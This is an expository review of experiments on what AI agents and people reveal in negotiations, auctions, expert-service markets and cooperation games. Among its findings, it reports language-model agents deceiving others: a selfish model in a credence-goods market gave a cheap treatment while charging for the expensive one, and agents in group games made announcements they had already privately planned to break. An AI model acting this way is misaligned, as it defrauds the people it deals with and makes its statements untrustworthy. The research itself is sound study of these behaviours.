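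These agents cooperated more by the definition used here, because they completed more of the sales that made the pair better off. Grok 4.7's overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 only because the score also measures how evenly the agents shared the gain. Whether that outcome is worse depends on how much one values equality.

Fuller disclosure benefited the agent that spoke first. With a limit of two messages, the first agent names a price and the second can only accept or reject it. If Ana goes first and knows that Ben's limit is $80, she can ask for $79. If she knows only that some price would suit them both, she risks losing the sale by asking for that much. When GPT-5.1's sellers made the offer, they took 69% of the gain with coarse disclosure and 97% with full disclosure. When the buyer made the offer, the sellers' share fell from 27% to less than 1%.

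Longer negotiations gave the second agent a chance to push back. With full disclosure, the average score among GPT-6 Sol's agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Even with six messages, Grok 4.7's sellers took almost 99% of the gain when they went first.

Full disclosure helped most when there was little to divide. If Ana's cost were $40 and Ben's value $45, only prices between those amounts would suit both, and they could easily miss that range. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four of the models. When the gain was 15 points or less, full disclosure raised every pair's Nash score, by between 0.08 and 0.78. When the gain was above 35 points, it lowered the scores of all three pairs that included GPT-5.1 and raised those of the other three by smaller amounts. Each group had only five combinations of cost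 and value, so these figures are rough.

### An auction with only one chance

Revealing exact values did the most harm in the auction, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price without seeing the others'. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

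Suppose the auction matches Ana and Ben. If he bids $70 and she asks $50, they trade at $60. Each can do better by being a little greedier, provided the other isn't. If he lowers his bid to $50 and she asks $50, he pays only $50. But if she raises her asking price to $70 at the same time, they don't trade and lose the whole $40 gain from trading. When they know each other's limits, their position resembles the game of chicken. Each wants to hold out for a better price if the other will yield, and they can't revise their prices if the trade fails.

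With full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Total gains fell for nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 97% to 78%), and rose only for Gemini 3.7 Flash. At both levels of disclosure, the agents found the right partners. They would have captured more than 99% of the possible gain if every profitable pair formed by their prices had traded.

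Full disclosure reduced trade most where even the least profitable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, presumably because agents who can see a wide gap between cost and value have more to compete for. Where that gain was small, several models completed more trades with full disclosure. All six pairings of different models also did worse in the auction with full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The auction result is therefore the most consistent of the three, although it comes from only 30 markets and a single-round auction. Agents might have recovered many of the lost trades if they could have revised their prices.

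### Telling only one side

Knowledge on both sides can hurt both, but in Erdogan and colleagues' auction, an agent that knew more than its counterpart usually got a larger share. Across the four models they tested this way, the sellers' share fell when only buyers had exact values and rose when only sellers had them.

With a single item, the advantage of knowing both agents' price limits depended on being able to propose a price. When bargaining was capped at two messages and the seller went first, telling only the seller both limits raised the seller's gain for all ten models, compared with coarse disclosure to both agents. When the buyer went first, sellers did the same or worse for nine of the ten models, since they could only accept or refuse. The comparison is imperfect because the uninformed agent also lost the assurance that some price would suit both.

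*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found no such advantage in a more complicated negotiation. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car deal, including the price, color, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. They scored each agent's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract) and averaged the scores over completed deals. The last column below also includes failed negotiations, scored as 0 for both agents.

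| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal | Combined score, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.95 |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.97 |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.87 |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.99 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did no better, and perhaps worse. More negotiations also failed, but with 100 negotiations in each row, that could be chance. Giving the list to both produced the highest combined score.

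The sellers' reasoning traces showed that they understood the list and had identified much of what the buyer wanted, but they used this mainly to make concessions and seldom asked for anything of similar value in return. The final price of a sedan depended much more on the first price either agent proposed than on how much either agent cared about price. When Cosentino and colleagues made agents with the list write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return, failures rose from 13% to 20% and the deals became no more efficient.

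The two studies revealed different kinds of information, which helps reconcile their results. A ranked list of priorities helps an agent find good trades but doesn't show the worst deal the counterpart would accept. An agent that sells one item and knows the buyer's limit only has to work out the price. Erdogan and colleagues also instructed their trading agents to calculate the counterpart's gain from each serious proposal whenever they had exact values. I suspect newer models with similar instructions would bargain harder over the car as well.

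### What one sentence can cost

An agent that bargains for someone needs to know that person's limit, so it can also reveal it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Their agents then traded real goods for them on the office messaging system without further instructions. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

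One agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, the budget every participant had received. The seller's agent asked for about $75 for a folding bike in poor condition, and they settled on $65. The announcement didn't lead the seller to demand the whole $100, although we can't tell what the bike would have sold for if the buyer's agent hadn't revealed its budget.

The model representing each person affected the price they got. Across four parallel markets, sellers earned $2.68 more for the same item when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 represented them instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants did not notice the difference and rated deals made by the two models as equally fair.

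In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much disclosure alone hurts a client by building SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds, bills and rental deposits. The counterpart is a script that, if the agent reveals its client's limit, offers exactly that amount and nothing better. Liu scores an agreement at the limit as 0 and the best one a faithful agent could reach as 1. A simple rule-based agent that bargained carefully averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the client's limit and changed nothing else, the agent's average fell to 0.00.

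That result follows directly from the script, so it shows the largest loss one sentence can cause rather than the usual loss. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. Two small models also had less to lose than the careful agent. Liu added the same kind of sentence to their first message and compared negotiations that ended in agreement both with and without it, excluding those in which the model had revealed the limit anyway. The sentence lowered their scores by 0.30 and 0.32.

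Models often revealed the limit without any such intervention. Across 17 models with publicly available weights, agents revealed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one billing dispute, the internet provider had offered a credit of $140. The client's agent asked for $165 but added that it needed at least $145, and it got $145. In 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed the limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it. They evidently treated the limit as a rule about what to accept but not as something to keep secret.

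An agent gains little by withholding information from a counterpart if it has too little information itself. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents exchanged books for employees after a five-minute chat with each about what they liked to read. In comparisons between pairs of books, the agents' preferences matched their owners' 61% of the time. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

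### Limits that show in the offers

An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if it never states it. Suppose Ben's agent has a limit of $3,000 and raises its offer in three equal steps, reaching the limit with the last one. A counterpart who knows this pattern and sees offers of $2,600 and $2,800 can predict the $3,000 limit.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) measured how well machine-learning programs could predict an agent's limit from the sequence and timing of its offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the agent's limit lay between $2,000 and $8,000, and its offers moved towards that limit along a fixed curve. The programs' predictions were within about $300 of the limit (5% of the range) in 82% to 83% of cases. Guessing the middle of the range would have been that close about 10% of the time.

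Rani then added random amounts to the offers, larger in the early rounds and smaller towards the end. The programs' accuracy dropped to between 33% and 40%. The added privacy also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90% and made negotiations take longer.

The simulation overstates how much an agent would usually leak, because its agent always concedes all the way to its limit if the negotiation lasts long enough. An agent that stopped earlier would reveal less. Rani's defense, however, may be weaker than it looks. Most of the programs had learned from agents that didn't randomize. One program that adapted to the new offers did only slightly better (34%), but all the programs were passive observers, and a real counterpart could make offers designed to test where the agent stops. An agent can blur these signals but can't easily remove them, like the buyers in Konovalov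 and Krajbich's experiments who refused quickly to hide their interest.

### Telling a mediator instead

Sharing exact limits helps two parties find a good trade, but it harms a party whose counterpart uses the information to demand more. A mediator could in principle find the trade without creating this risk. If Ana and Ben both tell a mediator their limits, the mediator can propose $60 without telling either of them the other's limit.

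Erdogan and colleagues tested mediation with four models in the 30 resource markets where the second agent had more room to extract. The mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximize the total gain, proposed one trade, which each agent privately accepted or refused. When the mediator knew both agents' exact values, the results were close to the best possible. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values.

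With less information, mediation did worse than direct negotiation. Agents who talk to each other can learn from refusals and counteroffers, but this mediator could make only one proposal. It also had a different goal from the agents and followed different rules, so who received the information doesn't fully explain its success with exact values. A self-interested mediator might have helped the pair much less.

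The mediator also had the true values because the researchers supplied them, whereas Ana and Ben would have to report their own. Suppose the mediator proposes the midpoint of the two reported limits. If Ana honestly reports $40 and Ben reports $60 instead of $80, he pays $50 instead of $60. Ana has the same incentive to misreport. If she reports $65 while he reports $60, no deal appears possible, and they lose the combined gain of $40 that honest reports would have secured.

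## What people do when they see an AI's goals or reasoning

An AI agent that bargains or gives advice often deals with a person rather than another agent. That person may know only that their partner is a machine, or may also learn what goal its owner gave it, read its reasoning, or talk to it before deciding. Learning the goal can help people a great deal, provided the machine actually follows it.

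### An expert who knows more than the customer

A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a big repair or a small one, but the customer can't, so the mechanic could do too little or charge too much. Economists call such services credence goods. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) set up online markets for a service of this kind, each with four experts and four customers who met only once.

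A customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and earned 10 points if the expert solved it. The expert could give an expensive treatment, which cost the expert 6 points and solved either problem, or a cheap one, which cost 2 points and solved only the small problem. Each expert posted a price for each treatment, and the customer picked an expert or left the market with 1.6 points. In the basic version, an expert could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In a second version, experts had to charge for the treatment they gave, and in a third, they had to solve the problem.

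About 300 experts could set prices and choose treatments themselves or leave both decisions to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, the model was always instructed to maximize the expert's earnings. In the other, experts who delegated picked one of four instructions. The two most popular were to maximize the expert's own earnings and to maximize the combined earnings of expert and customer, while 20% chose fairness between expert and customer. All 610 customers saw the prices and whether each expert had delegated, and about half also saw the model's instruction.

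Customers who looked only at prices would have chosen the wrong model. In the basic version, the selfish model posted prices of 3 and 5 points but always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5. The model that maximized combined earnings posted prices of 4 and 8 and treated customers honestly.

| Ana's choice | Ana's average result | Expert's average result |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish model, prices 3 and 5** | 0 | 3 |
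| **Combined-earnings model, prices 4 and 8** | 4 | 2 |
| **Leave the market** | 1.6 | 0 |

If Ana can read the second model's instruction, she can work out that it will solve a big problem, because withholding the expensive treatment would save 4 points in costs but destroy 10 points of value. Even if it always charged her 8 points, she would keep 2, which is more than she gets by leaving. If she can't read it, she can't know that the more expensive expert is the honest one.

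### When customers could read the instruction

The next table gives results for the basic version. Efficiency is the market's total earnings as a share of the most it could have earned.

| | Customers who chose an expert | Efficiency | Points per customer | Points per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert chose the instruction, customers saw it** | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| **Expert chose the instruction, customers didn't see it** | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
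| **Always selfish, customers saw it** | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| **Always selfish, customers didn't see it** | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose the instruction, disclosure raised efficiency by 22 percentage points, and most of the gain went to customers. The share of customers who picked a selfish model fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked a combined-earnings model rose from 20% to 58%. Experts who made their own decisions also lost customers, presumably because customers couldn't see their goals. Markets with only human experts reached an efficiency of 61%.

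When every model was selfish, disclosure drove customers away and left efficiency almost unchanged. But it protected the customers, who avoided bad deals and often went to human experts instead, raising the human experts' share of customers from 20% to 53%. Trading less was better for these customers, so the number of people who trust an expert is a poor measure of whether disclosure has worked.

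Most experts delegated in every version. Letting experts choose the instruction raised delegation by 6 percentage points in the basic version, 9 when they had to charge for the treatment they gave, and 6 when they had to solve the problem. Erlei could not compare delegation with and without disclosure, because the experts chose before any customer saw the market and didn't know that customers might read the instruction. If they had known, they would have had a reason to pick a kinder one. Kinder instructions would not harm customers if disclosure was honest, because the model would follow them too.

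Disclosure helped about as much when experts had to charge for the treatment they gave. Efficiency was 72% when customers saw the chosen instruction and 52% when they didn't, and experts earned 1.5 points instead of 1.0. Disclosure had less room to help when experts had to solve the problem, because that rule already prevents the worst fraud. Efficiency was then 94% with disclosure and 83% without it, but the four conditions did not differ significantly.

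### A true goal can still mislead

Ana also has to correctly work out what an instruction implies. In Erlei's simulations with models on both sides, the combined-earnings model overcharged customers 92% of the time when the rules forced it to solve the problem. This was consistent with its instruction, because overcharging moves points from the customer to the expert without reducing the total. The model instructed to be fair was less predictable. When it had to charge for the treatment it gave, it still gave the cheap treatment for a big problem about half the time.

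The same simulations show how much trade can fail when goals are hidden. Unless experts had to solve the customer's problem, no model acting as a customer chose an expert, even when the experts' instructions would have made them honest. The customer models assumed that every expert was selfish.

Outside the laboratory, an expert could display a generous instruction and run the model on a selfish one. Erlei warns that customers would then treat the disclosure as cheap talk, and argues for rules that make it credible. The evidence also comes from one model released in 2024 and from markets without reputations, whereas some customers cheated by a real garage would normally tell their friends.

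### Reasoning that persuades

Customers who read a model's goal learned something about its motives that they couldn't see from the prices, but reading a model's reasoning can make people trust its recommendation more than they should. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people online to act as hiring managers with an AI adviser. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

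In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model had the same ten past hiring decisions and the same two ratings of the candidate, for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the model didn't have this rating. They designed the task so that the model would predict better than people with two ratings but worse than people with all three.

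One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three. Chen and colleagues had edited these down from the model's raw reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the model, same information** | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| **Agreement, participants also knew personality fit** | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
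| **Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit (points)** | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Better-judged trust would mean relying on the model more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. In the second half, the model lacked the most important rating, and participants couldn't infer what that rating implied from the model's reasoning about education and experience. Participants relied on the model less than before, but the drop was only about 9 percentage points among those who saw reasoning, compared with 11.5 among those who saw none. Longer reasoning was no more convincing than shorter reasoning, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content.

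The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. According to Chen and colleagues, seeing reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half, when following the model was sensible. Those participants then had less to gain from the third rating, so their higher starting point may explain part of their smaller gain, rather than a loss of their own knowledge. The effects are also modest, since most participants who saw reasoning still overruled the model much more often once they had information the model lacked.

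The hiring adviser also differed from a strategic counterpart because it had nothing to gain from a wrong decision, so participants only had to judge whether it was competent. Ana has to judge whether Ben's model is on her side, and she earns less if she guesses wrong. People might read reasoning more suspiciously when they know that the writer profits from their trust, but such a writer also has a motive to be persuasive, which the adviser lacked. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about reading a counterpart's reasoning, but it doesn't measure how people would respond. It also doesn't show whether the displayed reasoning reflects what drives a model.

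### Talking to a language model before playing

In a repeated game, people can compare what a model tells them with what it does. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 students at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most knew they were playing against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, which had no memory of earlier games. In each round, the players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average.

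Some participants could not talk to the model, some could chat freely before each game, and others could chat before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated and the estimated share who followed each of four strategies, including tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) and Grim (defecting in every round after the partner first defects).

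| | Model, no chat | Model, chat before each game | Model, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Grim** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

One conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The model opened by cooperating in at least 89% of games in every condition, so the difference came from the participants. When cooperation broke down, the participant had defected first in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the condition. People who talk to each other can use later conversations to repair a breakdown, but the model rarely caused one.

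The conversations also gave participants unusually clear information about the model's intentions. Before a game, 98% of the model's contributions stated a rule for the whole game, usually to cooperate and to answer defection with defection. Only 21% of the participants' contributions contained any rule. Participants therefore learned that the model would cooperate and that it would retaliate if they exploited it.

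The strategy estimates suggest that people reciprocate when playing with a person but cooperate unconditionally with a machine. That conclusion is shaky because tit-for-tat, Grim and unconditional cooperation look identical until somebody defects. With chat, only about 16% of rounds against the model followed a defection, so there were few choices that could be used to distinguish the strategies. The difference in unconditional cooperation (40% with the model, 15% with a person) also narrowly missed statistical significance.

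Participants who could talk with their partner cooperated at least as much with the model as with a person. The gap of 8 percentage points in the model's favor was of borderline significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. But no pairs of people played in silence, so the experiment can't show whether talking removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines or whether these students had none to begin with. The two groups that chatted with the model were also tested in Lancaster, while the other two were tested in Birmingham. The researchers expected the location to make no difference. It seems very unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain the 8-point gap.

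### Promises made to a machine

In the conversations Anwar and Georgalos analyzed, participants who promised to return their partner's cooperation did so in 94% to 98% of the cases where the partner had cooperated. Participants who threatened to punish defection were less consistent, defecting in only 50% of the cases where the partner had defected.

These figures combine messages from both players, but by the paper's counts, participants wrote at most 33 of the 864 conditional promises and 14 of the 108 threats. The finding is therefore mainly about GPT-5.2, which kept its promises to cooperate but often did not carry out its threats to punish defection.

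Human participants made some commitment in 39% of their contributions before a game, or about 190 times. They defected in the first round of only about 43 of 504 games. Even if every one of those defections broke a commitment, by this rough estimate they kept more than three-quarters of their commitments in that round.

Even a selfish participant had a reason to keep a promise here, because anyone who broke one was likely to lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds, which the one-off trust games didn't have. The result therefore doesn't show that people feel bound by a promise to a machine.

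### Knowing only that the partner is a machine

Everyone who played GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI, but only those who could chat with it heard what it intended to do. Telling people that their partner is an AI can have the opposite effect on cooperation from telling them its goals.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review the evidence that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, which researchers call the machine penalty. They describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. The researchers told them, truthfully or not, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. The bots' strategy hadn't changed, so knowing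 this must have reduced cooperation.

More recent experiments with language models have mostly had similar results. Erlei cites a study by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less cooperative, trusting and fair once they knew the other player was GPT. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three supposed opponents: a person, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo made the choices for all three, but the label still affected most measures of cooperation. The sample is too small to tell how large such effects usually are. Labels may matter less in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where players saw only anonymous totals, the group's behavior predicted cooperation but partner labels did not.

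People may use the AI label as a substitute for information about goals. In another of Erlei's experiments, customers knew that the experts were language models but not what instructions the models had. In the basic version, 44% to 50% of customers chose an expert, compared with 66% when the experts were people. They were right to be suspicious, because all of these models were selfish and always cheated. Once customers could read the instructions, the expert's goal mattered much more to them than whether the expert was a person or a model.

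A law that requires AI agents to identify themselves as AI, but not to disclose their goals, could therefore reduce cooperation. People may still have good reasons to want to know, so this isn't an argument for hiding the label. But the label alone gives people no reason to trust an honest agent more than a selfish one.

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

Knowing that a machine will cooperate can also tempt people to take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less than with a person when defecting paid more. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI.

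The clearest case is a trust game in which the second player chose after learning that the first had cooperated. Second players could cooperate in return, which gave each side 70 points, or defect, which gave them 100 and the first player nothing. Among participants in the United States, 75% returned a person's cooperation, but only 34% returned an AI's. Doubt about whether the partner would cooperate can't explain this difference, because second players knew it already had. Returning cooperation meant giving up 30 points, so it appealed only to people who minded exploiting their partner more than losing those points. Most of these participants didn't mind exploiting an AI that much, so disclosing its good intentions more clearly would not have helped.

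The pattern is not universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

| | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | United States, with a person | United States, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returned cooperation in the trust game** | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
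| **Felt guilty after exploiting an AI (0 to 6)** | | 2.5 | | 0.7 |

Japanese participants did not treat people and AI agents significantly differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about equally often with both (41% to 42%), whereas Americans cooperated with 49% of people and 36% of AI agents. The samples are too small to rule out some exploitation of AI agents in Japan, but the gap between human and AI partners in the trust game was significantly smaller there than in the United States. The study appeared in 2025, but the researchers collected the Japanese data in 2021, so it doesn't show how people in either country treat today's language models.

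In Anwar and Georgalos's newer test, participants who couldn't chat with the model defected in 42% of first rounds, although the model almost always cooperated in those rounds. The researchers see this as the same exploitation of a benevolent machine. But greed is a poor explanation, because the model retaliated. Defecting throughout a game of average length would have earned about 105 points, compared with 150 for steady cooperation. Many participants probably didn't know how the model would respond, which also fits the rise in mutual cooperation from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Participants who could chat learned how the model would respond from the conversation at the start, rather than by playing.

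Defecting becomes the better strategy if a machine never retaliates. Against a partner that always cooperated, a participant who always defected would have earned 185 points in an average game, 35 more than a cooperator. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 experiments, argued in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for selfish ends if they realize it will cooperate "no matter what". Disclosing such a goal would show people that they could exploit the machine.

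People may respond better to an AI whose goal includes its own interests than to one that is purely generous. Erlei cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people exchanged messages with language models before a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation was high when the model was instructed to care about fairness, but not when it was instructed to be selfish or simply cooperative. Neither player could retaliate in a single round, so the fair models must have succeeded for another reason, perhaps because their messages made cooperation sound like an exchange.

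*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators was enough to stabilize cooperation among the rest of a large population. The benefit depended on how the other players adapted, and agents that cooperated only with partners of good reputation could also produce large-scale cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they believed were machines.

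## AI agents that announce their intentions to each other

AI agents that work together often tell each other what they are about to do, and usually nothing forces them to do it. Whether these announcements help depends on how often agents do what they announced and how the other agents interpret the announcements.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games for groups of three to five.

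| Game | Choice | What each agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | contribute 0 to 5 tokens | tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
| **Diner's dilemma** | cheap or expensive dish | 5 or 10 for the dish, minus an equal share of the bill (2 or 8 per dish) |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering, 1 for leaving it to others, −5 if nobody volunteers |
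| **El Farol bar** | go or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going otherwise, 0 at home |
| **Fishing** | catch 0 to 5 fish | own catch, or 0 if the group catches more than 3 fish per agent |
| **Weakest link** | effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times own effort |

In each test, one model made one decision. The prompt listed the action the model had publicly announced and the actions the others had announced, and the model then chose privately. The researchers wrote all the announcements themselves, covering every combination, so that each model faced the same situations. On average, models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of situations. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, and hardly changed with group size.

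### Who gains from a departure

Shi and colleagues sort an agent's departures from its announcement by their effect on that agent and on the group, assuming that everyone else does as announced. For example, three agents in the public goods game might each announce a contribution of 4 tokens.

| The first agent contributes | It earns | Each of the others earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4, as announced** | 7 | 7 | 21 |
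| **0** | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| **5** | 6.5 | 7.5 | 21.5 |

Contributing nothing is a selfish departure because the agent gains and the group loses, while contributing 5 is altruistic because the agent gives something up and the group gains.

In a win-win departure, the agent gains and the group is no worse off. Suppose three fishing agents announce catches of 2, 4 and 4. Together they would catch 10 fish, one more than the lake can sustain, and all would earn nothing. If the first agent catches only 1, it earns 1 and the others earn 4 each. A sabotaging departure helps neither the agent nor the group, such as catching enough fish to collapse a lake that would have survived the announced catches.

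Models made a win-win departure from their announcements 73% of the time when one was available, compared with 38% for selfish departures, 28% for altruistic ones and 19% for sabotaging ones. They were more willing to depart from an announcement when nobody suffered, but the opportunities came from different games, which may explain part of the gap.

### Whether these were broken promises

"Lie" is a poor word for many of these departures, though Shi and colleagues apply it to all of them. People choose their promises and seldom make pointless ones, but these models did not choose their announcements, many of which no sensible agent would make. In the weakest link game, for example, an agent that has announced an effort of 5 while another has announced 0 would lose 10 points by keeping its word, and nobody would benefit. The prompt also included an instruction to maximize one's own payout,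 and it described the statements as announcements rather than promises.

However, the prompt presented the announcement as the model's own, and people sometimes keep even promises that someone else made, as the students in Rome did in the trust game. A model could therefore reasonably have given the announcement some weight.

Several models apparently ignored their own announcements. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of public goods situations. A model that always contributes nothing would have the same rate, because five of the six possible announcements are to contribute something. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5 departed half the time, always selfishly, as a model would if it ordered the expensive dish whatever it had announced. In groups of three, DeepSeek-v3.2 also departed half the time, but always altruistically, so it must have ordered the cheap dish every time. The two models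 therefore had the same rate of "lying" in this game, although GPT-5 always defected and DeepSeek-v3.2 always cooperated.

GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated 20,428 explanations that models gave for departing from their announcements. About half didn't mention the announcement, with the share ranging from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Only about one in six openly described the choice as breaking a commitment or discussed the announcement strategically. Because the prompt asked for brief reasoning, leaving out the announcement is weak evidence that a model ignored it. Together with the fixed choices, though, these omissions suggest that the models were mostly maximizing their payoffs, as Shi and colleagues conclude.

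### Announcements the agents wrote themselves

The same group expected that models that depart from announcements assigned to them would also depart from ones they make themselves. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Five agents running the same model played one of the six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan naming its intended action. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions. Afterwards they saw everyone's announcements, actions and earnings, and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

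The first figure in each cell below is the share of announcements that agents did not follow. The second is the share of those cases in which the agent had already chosen, in its private plan, a different action from the one it announced.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 97%, 100% planned | 27%, 98% planned | 98%, 100% planned |
| **El Farol bar** | 49%, 32% planned | 37%, 74% planned | 99%, 100% planned |
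| **Fishing** | 74%, 54% planned | 54%, 89% planned | 10%, 28% planned |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 29%, 4% planned | 62%, 44% planned | 66%, 87% planned |
| **Public goods** | 25%, 92% planned | 20%, 92% planned | 88%, 95% planned |
| **Weakest link** | 15%, 76% planned | 0% | 25%, 75% planned |

No model was generally honest or dishonest. Announcements were most reliable in the weakest link game, as theory predicts. An agent that expects the others to put in an effort of 5 does best by putting in 5 itself, so an agent that announces high effort has a reason to follow through if the others believe it. In the diner's dilemma, the expensive dish gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the others order, so an agent that announces the cheap dish has a reason to order the expensive one anyway.

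Across all the games, about four in five departures were planned, meaning the announcement was already false when the agent made it. In the rest, the agent announced the action it intended to take and then chose another, sometimes with good reason. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, an agent no longer needs to volunteer once it hears that another player will. GPT-5.2's departures in that game were almost never planned.

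The difference matters because a counterpart who could see the private plan would learn of a planned departure but not of a change of mind. The plans are imperfect evidence of intention, however, because the model wrote them on request. The prompt also showed each agent its own plan again just before it acted, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan.

When GPT-5.2 played with people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, it nearly always kept its promises to return cooperation, whereas here it nearly always ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one. One possible reason is that a person playing alone against the model can punish it directly, while a diner in a group of five, like a player in a public goods game, can't single out a cheat. Differences in the prompts and the kinds of message may also have contributed. If one model's reliability can vary this much between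 settings, it would be a mistake to compare these percentages with how often people kept their promises in one-off trust games.

### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

Agents often became more honest with experience. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's agents went against all of their announcements in the first round, but only 6% in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. The rate fell because they mostly stopped announcing that they would cooperate. They still didn't cooperate, and their earnings stayed at 2 points, the result when everybody orders the expensive dish.

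The public goods game shows both possibilities. GPT-5.2's departures fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's from 100% to 8%. When agents contribute c tokens on average, each earns 5 + 0.5c. GPT-5.2's agents earned 5.03 in the last round, so they were contributing almost nothing and had become honest about it. Claude's earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents' average contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 tokens. Claude's agents also became more honest and more successful in the fishing game. All their lakes collapsed in the first round, but in the last round they earned 1.34 fish each.

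In the diner's dilemma, Llama's agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, but in nearly every round they cooperated by ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, close to the 3 points each agent gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2's agents departed from their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points each.

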